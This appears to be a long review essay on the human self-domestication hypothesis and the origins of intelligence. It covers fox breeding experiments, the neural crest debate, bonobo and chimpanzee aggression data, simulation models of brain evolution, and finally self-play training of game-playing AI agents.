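Floppy ears, probably the most famous result of the experiment, were almost as common in unselected foxes as in selected ones. White patches and curled tails differed much more between the two groups, but chance could have caused this. The population had passed through at least three bottlenecks, in Canada, on the way to Russia and at the start of the experiment, and a gene variant can become common by chance in a small population.

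Lord and colleagues also suspect that two of the traits are simply part of being calm. Foxes raise their tails when they are excited, so a curled tail may reflect mood rather than a change in the skeleton. Chronic stress suppresses breeding in captive animals, so calmer foxes should breed for longer. In an early study from the experiment, the less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year, and a fox that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early.

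No one seems to have published data on the third requirement for any of these traits. Under Wilkins and colleagues' neural crest hypothesis, the same gene variants make an animal tame and change its body, so the tamest foxes in the tame line should have the most white fur. The lack of data matters most for the human case, because anthropologists who treat a short face as a sign of a calm temper rely on this kind of link, and the fox experiment that made the idea famous has not established it.

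The evidence for the rest of the syndrome is also inconsistent. Lord and colleagues compared ten publications that define the syndrome and found no trait common to all ten definitions. They also reviewed seven well-studied domestic mammals, including dogs, cats, goats and pigs, and none met all three requirements. Domestic cats have the same skull shape as African wildcats. Only cats and dogs clearly have white patches more often than their wild relatives, and many other supposed traits occur only in modern breeds, which people deliberately created long after domestication.

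### Is there a syndrome at all?

Defenders of the syndrome replied quickly, as *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) recounts. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder correctly pointed out that finding signs of domestication in farmed foxes can't show that domestication has no typical signs. But if the foxes had these traits before Belyaev started, his selection for tameness did not produce them, and the belief that it did had been the reason for thinking that tameness causes them.

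Dominic Wright and colleagues objected that Lord and colleagues had built the disputed mechanism into their definition of domestication syndrome by counting only traits that become more common because of selection for tameness. Wright's group would define the syndrome by the traits domestic animals share, whatever the cause, and thinks that nearly all domestic animals differ from their wild relatives in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour.

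Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answered that many of the studies behind this shorter list compare the wrong animals. Researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses that escaped, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. They had compared domestic sheep with a European wild sheep whose line split from that of the domestic sheep's nearest wild relative more than a million years ago. Relative to skull size, dogs of average size have brains about as large as those of modern wolves. Lord and colleagues conclude that tameness is the only trait domestic animals reliably share, and that they share it because people don't call an animal domestic unless it is tame.

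Their standard is strict, and Wright's group may well be right that some changes are common. But the theory of human self-domestication requires more than that. If traits often change, but in varying directions and for unknown reasons, researchers cannot infer a calm temper from a small brow ridge.

### What the neural crest genes show

Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) also challenged the neural crest hypothesis directly, in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*. They accept that there is a small core of shared traits but doubt that it needs a single cause. Their main argument is that even if a gene helps to build the adrenal glands, the face and the skin, a particular variant of it need not alter all three. The hypothesis requires that some variants do alter all three and that domestication favoured them.

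Breeding experiments have found little evidence of gene variants that each affect several domestication traits. When researchers crossed chickens for two generations, several of these traits seemed to depend on the same stretches of DNA. Further generations of crossing, which gradually separates neighbouring genes, showed that the traits depend on different genes that lie close together. Selection on one gene can carry along its neighbours, so traits may change together even if their causes are unrelated. Lord and colleagues report that in rats selected for tameness, the animals that inherit white spots are not especially likely to inherit reduced fear.

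The evidence from gene lists has a related problem. Studies of dogs, rabbits and foxes had reported signs of selection on genes that act in the neural crest, but these genes also act in many other tissues, above all in the developing brain. Johnsson and colleagues say that calling them neural crest genes is like calling anything French "Paris-associated". The method also tends to pick up recent selection, and two of the strongest signals in chickens come from changes long after people first kept the birds.

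These objections apply equally to the 41 genes that Theofanopoulou and colleagues found under selection in both humans and domestic animals. Zanella and colleagues' experiment on BAZ1B holds up better because it tested the gene directly. However, it did not show that the changes near BAZ1B that distinguish us from Neanderthals alter both face and temperament on their own. Johnsson and colleagues are asking for a variant that does this, and they advise researchers in other fields not to adopt any genetic mechanism of domestication yet.

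Wilkins and colleagues replied in 2021 that their critics had misrepresented them and that the neural crest hypothesis had prompted useful research. They also named three findings that would refute it: removing crest cells from an embryo causes none of the expected changes, domestic animals have as many crest cells as their wild relatives, or domestic animals carry no mutations in crest genes. The third is a weak test, because so many genes act in the crest that a search will almost certainly find a few mutations. Counting cells would be a serious test. Wilkins and colleagues had proposed comparing the crest cells of chickens and junglefowl in 2014, but Johnsson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no such study had appeared.

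Skulls allow a less direct test, because some skull bones grow from neural crest cells and others from another embryonic tissue, the mesoderm. According to *Modularity patterns in mammalian domestication*, the hypothesis predicts that domestic animals will differ from one another more than wild ones do, with the largest differences in the bones that grow from the crest. Gleeson and Wilson judge that research on body shape has so far given equivocal results.

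### Rats that nobody tried to tame

Gleeson and Wilson offer another explanation for the traits that domestic animals do share. In captivity, males no longer win mates by fighting, and females can no longer choose freely among them. Females can breed more often because food is reliable and predators are absent. They are also under great stress, and those that cope best leave the most young. Any species that goes through these changes should evolve similar traits, even if no gene links the traits together.

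In an old experiment, Helen King and Henry Donaldson kept wild-caught Norway rats for 25 generations to study the effects of captivity, and made no attempt to tame them. Only six of the 20 wild females bred, and most of those six neglected or killed their litters. The early rats ran wildly about their cages and gnawed the wire. Later generations were fertile and calm, and some rats had white patches, new coat colours or shortened tails.

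The Siberian foxes that breeders selected for aggression also have domestication traits, and their skulls differ little from those of the tame line. If selection for tameness had caused these traits, selection for aggression should have removed them.

The neural crest still has a role in this account, but only because so many of the traits involved in reproduction develop from it, including antlers, large canine teeth and parts of the hormonal system. In many primates, males have heavy brow ridges or cheek flanges that they use in fights or displays. A species in which males compete less by fighting would lose some of these traits, and its males would look more like its females.

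If this explanation applies to people, the skulls are much weaker evidence of temper. Smaller brows could mean that males no longer benefited from fighting, which is close to what Wrangham argues. But they could also mean that women chose mates differently, or that mothers' bodies had adapted to having help with their children. Gleeson and Wilson mention all of these possibilities and admit that an explanation with several causes will be harder to test. It is hard to think of a change in a domestic animal that none of their four pathways could explain.

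### Aggression cells in the fox brain

The rats and the aggressive foxes show that captivity may explain white fur, but they don't explain why tame and aggressive foxes behave so differently. *Cornell study finds fewer aggression-linked neurons in tame foxes* (2026) describes a difference in their brains, reported in November 2026 by a team led by the Cornell molecular biologist Eirene Markenscoff-Papadimitriou. The researchers looked at the ventromedial hypothalamus, a small area near the base of the brain. In mice, some cells there have a receptor for the hormone oestrogen, and switching those cells on with light can make a mouse attack another mouse.

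The Siberian colony's scientists gave the team nine preserved brains, three each from tame, aggressive and wild foxes. The team sliced the brains thinly and labelled the cell types with a fluorescent method. The tame foxes had fewer cells with the oestrogen receptor than the other foxes.

The result is preliminary because each group had only three animals. The lines are also small, so they could have come to differ by chance, as Lord and colleagues warned about the coats. Nobody has yet changed the number of these cells in a fox and watched its behaviour, and the same area affects mothering and energy use as well as aggression.

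Still, if the result holds, it fits Belyaev's idea about temperament much better than his idea about bodily traits. Both the aggressive and the tame foxes live in captivity, so captivity can't account for the difference between them. The hypothalamus grows from the neural tube, not the neural crest, so a shortage of crest cells is not the obvious cause. Johnsson and colleagues had already noted that selection on fearful behaviour might change an animal's breeding season through the hypothalamus. Selection can apparently make an animal less aggressive by changing its brain directly, without requiring the rest of the syndrome.

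### How often do bonobos fight?

Bonobos were the theory's example of a wild species that had tamed itself. The evidence that they were milder than chimpanzees came partly from studies that counted whatever aggression observers happened to see, and observers used different methods for the two species. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, used the same method for both. Observers followed one adult male at a time and recorded each push, bite, charge or chase, in three bonobo communities at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo and two chimpanzee communities at Gombe in Tanzania.

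| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Males followed | 12 | 14 |
| Hours of observation | 2,047 | 7,309 |
| Aggressive acts per hour, typical male | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| Acts with physical contact per hour, typical male | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Share of acts in which the male attacked a female | 3% | 32% |
| Share of acts in which a female attacked the male | 16% | 2% |
| Share of the male's attacks made with male allies | 1% | 13% |

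Male bonobos were involved in aggression almost three times as often as male chimpanzees, and the gap was as large for acts with physical contact. One of the chimpanzee communities had only two adult males, which limited how much they could fight each other, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. In other respects the bonobos behaved as Hare, Wobber and Wrangham had predicted, in that males seldom attacked females and females often attacked males.

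The results on mating are a bigger problem for the theory. Hare and his co-authors had written that aggression lowers a male bonobo's reproductive success. At Kokolopori, the males that made the most physical attacks mated more often with females whose swellings signalled fertility. The two males with the highest rates of physical attack fathered 80% of the offspring sired by the studied males. Present-day selection in this direction would not make males less aggressive.

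### Why rare fights can be a bad sign

Mouginot and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees fight less often because fighting has worse consequences for them. They refer to the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model in biology in which two animals compete for something worth V. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove only displays, and gives way if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by C, which is greater than V. The table gives the average payoff to the animal in each row.

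| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose that a share p of the population plays Hawk. The mix is stable when both strategies do equally well:

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

which gives p = V/C. If the prize is worth 2 and an injury costs 4, half the animals play Hawk, and a quarter of all meetings turn into fights. If an injury costs 20, only a tenth play Hawk, and one meeting in a hundred becomes a fight.

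Fights between male chimpanzees can be deadly because allies may join in. They can also leave the group weaker against its neighbours, because the males need one another to defend its territory. Male bonobos rarely form such alliances, and the loser of a fight seldom faces worse than a chase. On this reading, chimpanzees fight less than bonobos because fighting is more dangerous for them, and they may be no milder in temper.

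The same reasoning raises a problem for the claim that people became less hot-tempered. Human societies have few open fights between men, and Wrangham treats this as evidence that reactive aggression declined. But spears, allies and the ability to plan revenge all raise C, the cost of fighting, so they would make fights rare even among men as hot-tempered as chimpanzees. The model can't show that this happened, but it does show that a low rate of violence is poor evidence of a changed temper unless C has stayed the same.

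### Hare's reply, and apes in zoos

Hare told The New York Times (2024) that the study was "absolutely worth its weight in gold" and that parts of the hypothesis "clearly need refinement". He thought researchers might have to consider different kinds of aggression separately. But he said the two species are still very different, because chimpanzees murder and bonobos don't. Mouginot and colleagues agree about the killing, and add that chimpanzee skeletons in museums have more injuries than bonobo skeletons.

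Hare's reply is consistent with the claim that bonobos are less dangerous than chimpanzees, but it makes them a poor model for humans. Chimpanzees' deadly raids on their neighbours are proactive aggression, while everyday squabbles within a group are mostly reactive. If bonobos have lost only the proactive kind, they are nearly the reverse of the humans in Wrangham's theory, who became less reactive but kept their proactive aggression. Dogs may be similar to bonobos. According to Mouginot and colleagues, dogs show less collective aggression between groups than wolves do, but not less of every kind of aggression within the group.

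*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (March 2026) compares 101 zoo chimpanzees in nine groups with 88 zoo bonobos in 13. Zoo animals of both species get regular meals and face no predators, so differences in habitat matter less than they do in the wild. After allowing for group size and the ratio of males to females, the researchers found no difference between the species in overall or physical aggression. As in the wild, chimpanzee males tended to attack females, and bonobo females tended to attack males.

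The wild bonobos fought more than the wild chimpanzees, while the zoo bonobos fought about as much as the zoo chimpanzees. This may be partly because groups of the same species differ so much. University of Antwerp's *The “peaceful bonobo” myth may be overstated* reports that both species had some of the most aggressive groups in the study and some of the least aggressive, so it is risky to generalise from the five wild communities. Zoo apes also can't raid their neighbours, so the study does not test Hare's point about killing.

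Nevertheless, both studies contradict the idea that male bonobos are generally less aggressive than male chimpanzees. They do not contradict the 2007 rope experiments, which measured tolerance between two animals near food. A species can evidently be tolerant near food and aggressive at other times. This distinction may help the cognition claim, because the ability to learn and work beside others plausibly depends more on tolerance at close quarters than on how often animals fight. But then supporters should measure tolerance directly instead of inferring it from low aggression.

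### Did human faces change by selection?

Because living apes are a doubtful guide, the argument has to rely more on fossils. A 2025 paper, *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, considers what mating systems and competition within each sex imply for the heavy build of early human skulls. It also repeats Marcelo Sánchez-Villagra and Carel van Schaik's point that ideas about the neural crest are inherently hard to test directly in extinct humans.

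Hubbe and Harvati (2026) tested whether selection caused the change in skulls by fitting models of evolutionary change to 87 skulls. Under steady selection, a trait's average keeps moving in one direction. Under neutral change, or genetic drift, it wanders at random because in every generation some people happen to leave more children than others. Under stasis, it varies around a fixed value. Neutral change and stasis fitted the skulls better than steady selection did.

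A rough calculation shows how far drift could take a trait. After t generations in a population with N breeding adults, the typical distance that the average has wandered, in standard deviations of the trait, is about

√(h²t/N)

where h² is the heritability, as in the breeder's equation. Take a heritability of 0.4 and 80,000 years, or 3,200 generations. With 10,000 breeding adults the typical distance is 0.36 standard deviations. With only 1,000 it is 1.13.

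Cieri and colleagues measured a change in brows of 1.5 standard deviations. That is about four times the typical drift in the larger population, which would be very unlikely by chance, but not much more than the typical drift in the smaller one. Drift is therefore a plausible explanation if the ancestors of the people in the sample lived in small, fairly isolated populations, but much less plausible if they belonged to a single large population.

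Hubbe and Harvati's result counts most heavily against the version of the theory in which executions steadily selected for calmer people over 300,000 years and faces shrank as people became calmer. It counts less against a short burst of selection, because a model of steady change would fit that poorly too. With so few skulls over so long a period, a weak trend is also hard to distinguish from random change. People may still have become calmer without any effect on their faces, but in that case the skulls are not evidence that they did.

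### A calmer temper or a stronger brake

In the 2020 review *Human Social Evolution*, Shilton and colleagues accept that people behave more peacefully than their ancestors did, but attribute this to selection for self-control. In the tame foxes, the aggressive impulse seems weaker, and the Cornell result suggests where in the brain it may have weakened. On the self-control view, the impulse in humans may be about as strong as before, but people have become better at restraining it.

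The two explanations predict different things when self-control fails. If people had lost their reactive aggression, drink, exhaustion or injury to the parts of the brain that restrain impulses should not bring much of it back. Drunken fights are common enough to suggest that much of the impulse remains. Some would remain on either account, though, so these fights only help to limit how far self-domestication can have reduced it.

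Wrangham objects that a bully with self-control still gains by attacking. This is fair if self-control is meant to be the whole explanation, so Shilton and colleagues need a reason why restraint was beneficial. The need to keep partners, carers or allies would be one.

The choice between the two explanations matters most for the claim about cognition. In Hare's version, calm came first and let people use and then improve their social abilities. If people instead became calm through self-control, the order is at least partly reversed, because holding back an impulse is itself a cognitive skill, and calm would be one of the results of intelligence rather than its cause. MacLean's finding that species with larger brains are better at self-control fits that order.

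No study since 2020 has tested the cognition claim directly in humans, and it is hard to see how one could, since nobody can raise people with an ancestral temperament and compare how they learn. The best evidence still comes from dogs and foxes, where researchers can change temperament and then test social skills. The results on fox kits and wolves suggest that calm lets an animal use abilities it already has. To explain human minds, calm would also have to lead to new abilities. The fox experiment could in principle test this if breeders kept the tame line going and measured whether its social skills continue to improve after its temperament has stopped changing.

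## Models that compare rivalry, cooperation and ecology, 2006 to 2026

We can't experiment on our ancestors, but researchers can turn a theory into equations or a computer program, simulate animals reproducing over thousands of generations, and see whether large brains evolve. This requires them to specify the disadvantages and benefits of a large brain, which the theorists had mostly left vague. Modellers have made very different assumptions about both, and these differences explain most of the disagreement between their results.

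### Runaway rivalry among males

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates the rivalry theory with groups of 50 to 150 individuals. Males compete for mates using social strategies, such as deceiving a rival or forming an alliance. They occasionally invent these strategies and often copy them from one another. Genes control how easily a brain learns strategies and how many it can hold. A male with more and better strategies wins more contests and fathers more young.

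Both abilities reduce a child's chance of surviving to adulthood. With the published settings, a child with the best possible brain is about 22% less likely to survive than one with neither ability. The reproductive benefit of cleverness is much larger. In the standard version, a male that wins 60% of his contests is about 1.8 times as likely to father any given child as one that wins half of them.

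Gavrilets and Vose varied group size, the number of genes involved, the brain's maximum capacity, the rewards of winning, and how much harder the better strategies were to learn. In most runs little happened for 5,000 to 25,000 generations. Using strategies requires both the ability to learn them and room to store them, so a mutation that improves only one is a disadvantage. Once both had spread, brains improved rapidly, then stopped improving within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations because they had become too great a burden or reached the maximum capacity.

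So Humphrey's ratchet can work, at least when winners gain so much and brains are so small a burden. The simulation is less informative about whether rivalry drove the ratchet. Only males use their strategies, while females bear the same burden without any benefit. The strategies are useful things that males can copy from one another. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues note in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) that the simulation could equally be read as a model of culture. Gavrilets and Vose also did not try to explain why the explosion happened in only one lineage.

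### Small networks that play social dilemmas

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated individuals that used their brains to decide whether to cooperate. Each brain was a small neural network, a set of connected units that turns inputs into a decision. The inputs were both players' payoffs in the previous round, and the output was the probability of cooperating in the next. A network could have up to ten units for computing and ten for memory. An individual with neither always made the same move. Mutations added or removed units, and larger networks reduced fitness.

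Populations of 50 individuals evolved for 50,000 generations, with every individual playing repeatedly against every other. Each population played one of two mixed-motive games, the Prisoner's Dilemma or the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift, and shovelling alone is better than not getting home.

| A player's payoff for | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift game |
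|---|---|---|
| Defecting against a cooperator | 7 | 8 |
| Cooperating with a cooperator | 6 | 5 |
| Cooperating with a defector | 1 | 2 |
| Defecting against a defector | 2 | 1 |

McNally and colleagues measured how strongly selection favoured larger networks in each generation. It favoured them most while cooperation was spreading from a low level. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma show why:

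1. When everyone defects, everyone gets 2 a round. A larger network finds nobody to cooperate with, so it is a waste.
2. When some individuals are willing to cooperate, a network that remembers what its partner did can get 6 a round from them. With a defector it loses 1 point in the first round and then stops cooperating. Its extra units now pay for themselves.
3. When almost everyone cooperates, an individual with no network that always cooperates also gets 6 a round, and saves the cost of the units. Simple cooperators spread, defectors exploit them, and cooperation collapses.

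This result makes it hard to separate the cooperative account of intelligence from the Machiavellian one. Larger networks were useful because cooperation was beneficial and they could tell cooperators from cheats. Some evolved to cheat more cleverly, by cooperating at first and then defecting. More complex strategies selected for other complex strategies that could outwit them, which McNally and colleagues call a Machiavellian arms race. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was somewhat rarer on average when networks were larger, although its level also varied more.

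McNally and colleagues add that close kinship may hinder the evolution of intelligence, because relatives do well by helping one another unconditionally and don't need to keep track of who deserves help. This is awkward for the cooperative breeding hypothesis, because marmosets that give food without being asked or repaid are close to the simple cooperators of the third stage, which need no network. But the simulation can't show that shared care had no effect on human minds, because it models only the choice between cooperating and defecting, not how a baby learns to win over its carers.

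### Cleverness that makes cooperation pay

Dos Santos and West (2018), in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, modelled the evolution of both traits to study how cooperation survived when people began to live in larger groups of strangers. They suggest that cooperation began among relatives, and that greater intelligence later made joint work so productive that people benefited from cooperating even with non-relatives.

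Their idea is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose a person pays 1 to contribute to a joint task, and the group shares the benefit b equally among its n members. The contribution is worth making if

b/n + r × b(n − 1)/n > 1

where r is the relatedness between members. In a group of five with b = 3 and r = 0.25, the left side is 1.2, so contributing pays. In a group of ten strangers it falls to 0.3. Contributing pays there only if cleverness has raised b above 10, more than three times its original value.

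Dos Santos and West considered several ways cleverness might be an advantage. It could increase the benefits of cooperation, give extra benefits when clever cooperators work together, let the clever exploit the less clever, or do all of these. They found that cooperation can evolve first and favour better cognition, which then favours more cooperation and protects it when relatedness drops. The result depends heavily on the premise that cleverness makes joint work more productive. This is plausible for hunting large animals, but the size of the effect can't be determined from the model.

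Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, modelled how the ability to collaborate evolves in groups that produce shared benefits either by dealing with nature or by competing directly with other groups. The ability was more likely to evolve first through conflict between groups, after which people could use and improve it in dealing with nature. Cooperation within a group and rivalry between groups are then parts of a single explanation, as they are, on a smaller scale, in Wrangham's execution hypothesis.

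### Helpers in harsh places

When the critics of cooperative breeding asked for a model of shared care in 2016, one already existed, but it models the evolution of a learned habit rather than of brains. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* (Smaldino, Newson and colleagues, 2013) simulates family groups whose members are born, marry, have children and die on roughly the same schedule as living foragers. At 18 each person becomes either a helper, who contributes a lot to raising the family group's children, or a freeloader, who contributes much less. The chance of becoming a helper equals the share of helpers among the adults of the family the person grew up in. Children die if their mothers can't gather enough for them.

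Smaldino and colleagues varied how many resources a child needed relative to what was available, how far people could adapt genetically, and how much conditions changed from year to year. Harsher environments produced more helpers. Variable environments could allow groups to survive with fewer helpers.

Two of the simulation's assumptions favour this outcome. The first is that helping puts women of childbearing age at some disadvantage but leaves men and older women no worse off overall. The second is that children copy family members at random, so helping spreads whenever families with many helpers raise more children, even if the helpers themselves have fewer. Under these assumptions, the simulation supports the view that a drier, harsher Africa could have pushed human ancestors towards sharing care. It doesn't test whether shared care then changed how their minds worked.

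### Growing a brain on an energy budget

In all these simulations brain size has no unit, so nobody can compare it with the size of a skull. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, predicted brain and body size in kilograms by making their simulated individuals, all female, spend energy on their brains.

A body in their model consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Each tissue needs energy to build and to maintain, and a kilogram of brain needs about ten times as much upkeep as a kilogram of ordinary tissue. At each age, the brain grows at the rate

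u × (energy budget − upkeep of all tissues) / (energy needed to build a kilogram of brain)

where u is the share of the spare energy that goes to the brain. The other tissues grow in the same way from their own shares. What evolves is the schedule of these shares over a lifetime. A female that puts more into her brain early on has less for growing her body or for reproduction.

The brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills, so an adult's skill is proportional to the mass of her brain. Skill matters because it increases the energy she can obtain. González-Forero and Gardner distinguished four kinds of challenge: she can face nature alone, face nature with a partner of the same age, compete with another individual, or join a partner against another pair. Apart from some help from her mother while she is young, her rate of success is

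competence / (competence + difficulty)

Competence increases with skill. A challenge from nature has a fixed difficulty, while a rival's difficulty equals the rival's competence. The table gives the rates implied by the published settings for an adult whose partners and rivals all have the skill of a modern human in the model. In the second row, only her own skill is halved.

| | Alone against nature | With a partner against nature | Against a rival | With a partner against a rival pair |
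|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with full skill | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Success with half the skill | 74% | 82% | 24% | 33% |
| Share of challenges that best reproduces *Homo sapiens* | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

If her skill is halved, she loses 16 percentage points when she works alone but only 8 with a skilled partner, who makes up for part of the loss. Cooperation favours smaller brains because an individual can save energy by relying on somebody else's brain.

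A small brain hurts her most in rivalry, where she loses 26 points, and this is the pressure Humphrey described. But rivalry is zero-sum, so two equally skilled rivals each win half the time, however skilled they are. If a whole population doubles its skill, nobody gets more food, and everyone has a bigger brain to feed. In some versions of the model, rivalry produced larger brains than ours on smaller bodies. Moderately frequent competition could also produce endless cycles in brain size, or a collapse in which females stopped investing in brain and body and reproduced early.

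González-Forero and Gardner tried all mixtures of the four challenges and compared the results with real skeletons. The best mixture predicted an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the 1.31 kilograms observed in women, and roughly the right ages for childhood and adolescence. For Neanderthals, whose brains were larger, the best mixture was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative. They concluded that ecological challenges drove the growth of the human brain, that cooperation held it back, and that competition between individuals was unimportant.

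### How far to trust the verdict for ecology

Thirteen of the model's numbers come from measurements of real bodies. González-Forero and Gardner chose nine others, including the energy used in learning and the effectiveness of skill, from plausible ranges so that the model would reproduce human growth when all challenges were ecological. They added partners and rivals only afterwards. This favored ecology, and tuning the nine numbers to a more social life might have produced a different best mixture, so the exact 60% deserves little weight. The finding that cooperation shrinks brains is more reliable, because it follows from letting one partner's skill replace the other's. But it would not hold if working together required separate skills, such as reading a partner's intentions, and the model has only one kind of skill.

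The shape of the learning curve matters at least as much as the mixture of challenges. In the model, brains of human size evolved only when each new skill kept adding a good deal to what an individual could obtain. If the gains faded quickly, brains stayed smaller. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might have kept human gains from fading, since people can go on learning from those around them. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, calls ecology the clear winner but points out that the model leaves out cultural learning, so its role remains speculative. The obvious way to check the curve would be to measure how fast people's skills increase with age, but few such measurements exist.

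This leaves room for the self-domestication hypothesis. In Hare's version, calmer people could learn from more people. If so, tolerance would affect the learning curve and not the mixture of challenges, and a result in favor of ecology would be compatible with his hypothesis.

This result also does not count against shared child care. The cooperation that shrinks brains in the model is between adults of the same age, whereas a grandmother who feeds a child supplies energy to a brain that is still growing. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, note that a human-sized brain evolves in the model only if children receive substantial care from mothers or others. This agrees with Burkart's later, narrower claim that helpers made large brains possible but were not the reason they evolved.

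The result most damages the idea that rivalry explains brain size. It matters less for the cooperation-first accounts, which mainly concern what people do with their brains, and Hare had already looked elsewhere for the cause of brain growth. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that a life in which 40% of challenges involve a partner could have shaped human thinking towards cooperation, even if it did not make brains bigger.

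### Brains as a by-product of fertility

The 2018 calculation gave only the end point of evolution. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used newer mathematics to follow the whole path, starting from ancestors with brains and bodies like those of the australopiths, small-brained human relatives. In this model, the brain evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms when solitary challenges became more common and the gains from learning faded more slowly.

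The new method also separates traits that selection acts on directly from traits that change along with them. In the model, survival is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries, so selection acts directly only on follicle number. Brains grew because females that developed larger brains also tended to have more follicles later in life. Ecology and culture created this link by changing how bodies develop, and without it brain size would not have evolved. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the human brain in the model as a by-product of selection for fertility.

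This is less radical than it sounds, because a larger brain in the model still helps a female get food, which supplies the energy for her follicles. The model has no direct selection on brains because González-Forero left out any effect of intelligence on survival, which he and Gómez-Robles say researchers could add. The revision changes little in the dispute over rivalry and cooperation, because it uses the same challenges and the same best mixtures.

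The model's results do depend on the starting point. When the simulated ancestors had small bodies, brains could shrink to nothing under the human mixture of challenges, but they still grew under ecological challenges alone. The simulated paths also fit the fossils less well than the end points do. The simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling at the right value.

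### Diet and group size in living primates

Comparisons of living species also point towards ecology. In 1992 Dunbar found that neocortex size correlated with group size and not with ecological measures. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) found nearly the reverse in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. One possible reason is that fruit is harder to find than leaves because it is scattered and ripens at different times.

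Later comparisons found more support for social explanations of brain size. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that diet was consistently associated with brain size in primates, but they also found some evidence for a link with sociality. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* reports that the distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard food is to find, predicted brain size better than population density did. Population density mattered about as much as distance for the region at the very front of the brain, but had no significant effect on a neighbouring region further back.

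González-Forero and Gómez-Robles object that these correlations don't show what caused what. Species with big brains may be able to live in larger groups, whatever made their brains big. Likewise, a clever animal may be better at living on fruit. Fruit is also richer in energy than leaves, so it may have allowed larger brains without requiring them. The comparisons and the energy model have different weaknesses, so their agreement on ecology is some evidence for it. But a correlation across primates can't explain why the human brain became so much larger than those of other primates.

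### Programs that can steal energy

The newest of these models, *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), has computer programs in place of brains. It starts with 16,384 of them, each made of 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, an old microprocessor. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and meets another program. Each instruction a program carries out uses one unit, and the program with more energy runs faster. No rule makes programs reproduce. Code that copies itself over a partner has to arise by chance, and it can be as short as 11 bytes.

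One instruction steals energy from the partner, but a fifth of that energy is lost in the transfer. The table shows how much energy the row program gains in one meeting if making a copy uses 11 units and a theft takes 16.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not steal** | 13 | −3 |
| **Steals** | 25.8 | 9.8 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs meet at random and don't remember earlier meetings, so standard theory predicts that thieves will take over. Instead, self-copying programs evolved and stealing remained rare. Jha and colleagues explain that theft destroys energy both programs need, so a thief may run out before it finishes copying itself. Programs that don't steal build up reserves over many rounds, which make them faster. Some stopped a thief halfway and wrote over its code.

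Jha and colleagues tested whether random mutations were simply breaking the thieves' code by switching mutations off and seeding a random population with a few working copiers and a few thieving instructions. Thieves remained a minority, and did significantly worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16. Programs that met only their neighbours became more complex than those that met at random. When energy was unevenly spread, the programs that met only their neighbours kept their energy and complexity, while those that met at random declined in both.

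Like González-Forero and Gardner, Jha and colleagues assumed that thinking and social behaviour draw on the same energy budget. They got a different result for cooperation because they defined it differently. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a cooperator lets a partner do some of the thinking, which makes a large brain less useful. In Jha and colleagues' model, a cooperator merely refrains from theft and uses the energy it saves for more computation.

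The conditions are favourable to honest programs. The free supply of 24 units is more than twice what a copy needs, so no program has to steal to reproduce. Jha and colleagues also made all theft wasteful, because theft without loss would be a plain transfer and would turn the dilemma into pure competition. Even the cooperators reproduce by erasing their partners, so they are not gentle in any ordinary sense.

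## Competitive and cooperative training of game-playing agents, 2017 to 2023

The dispute over human intelligence reached AI research through people who train agents to play games. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cited Humphrey's 1976 paper and Wrangham's work on self-domestication alongside the programs that had mastered Go and chess. An agent can learn only what its environment can teach it, and designing ever harder environments by hand is laborious. The researchers wanted to know whether agents could set one another harder problems instead.

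Leibo and colleagues begin with a game in which a single player places black stones on a 19 by 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a ring of stones along the edge, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. Leibo and colleagues use the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of new challenges that interacting learners create for one another.

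### Why self-play sets the right difficulty

A beginner that plays only grandmasters loses every game, so it can't learn from the results which of its moves were better. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner, so each side wins about half the time and each result carries about one bit of information. A game that the learner has a 1% chance of winning carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Self-play also becomes harder as the learner improves, without a designer adjusting the difficulty. When the learner finds a way to exploit a weakness in its copy, it has the same weakness itself and next has to learn to correct it.

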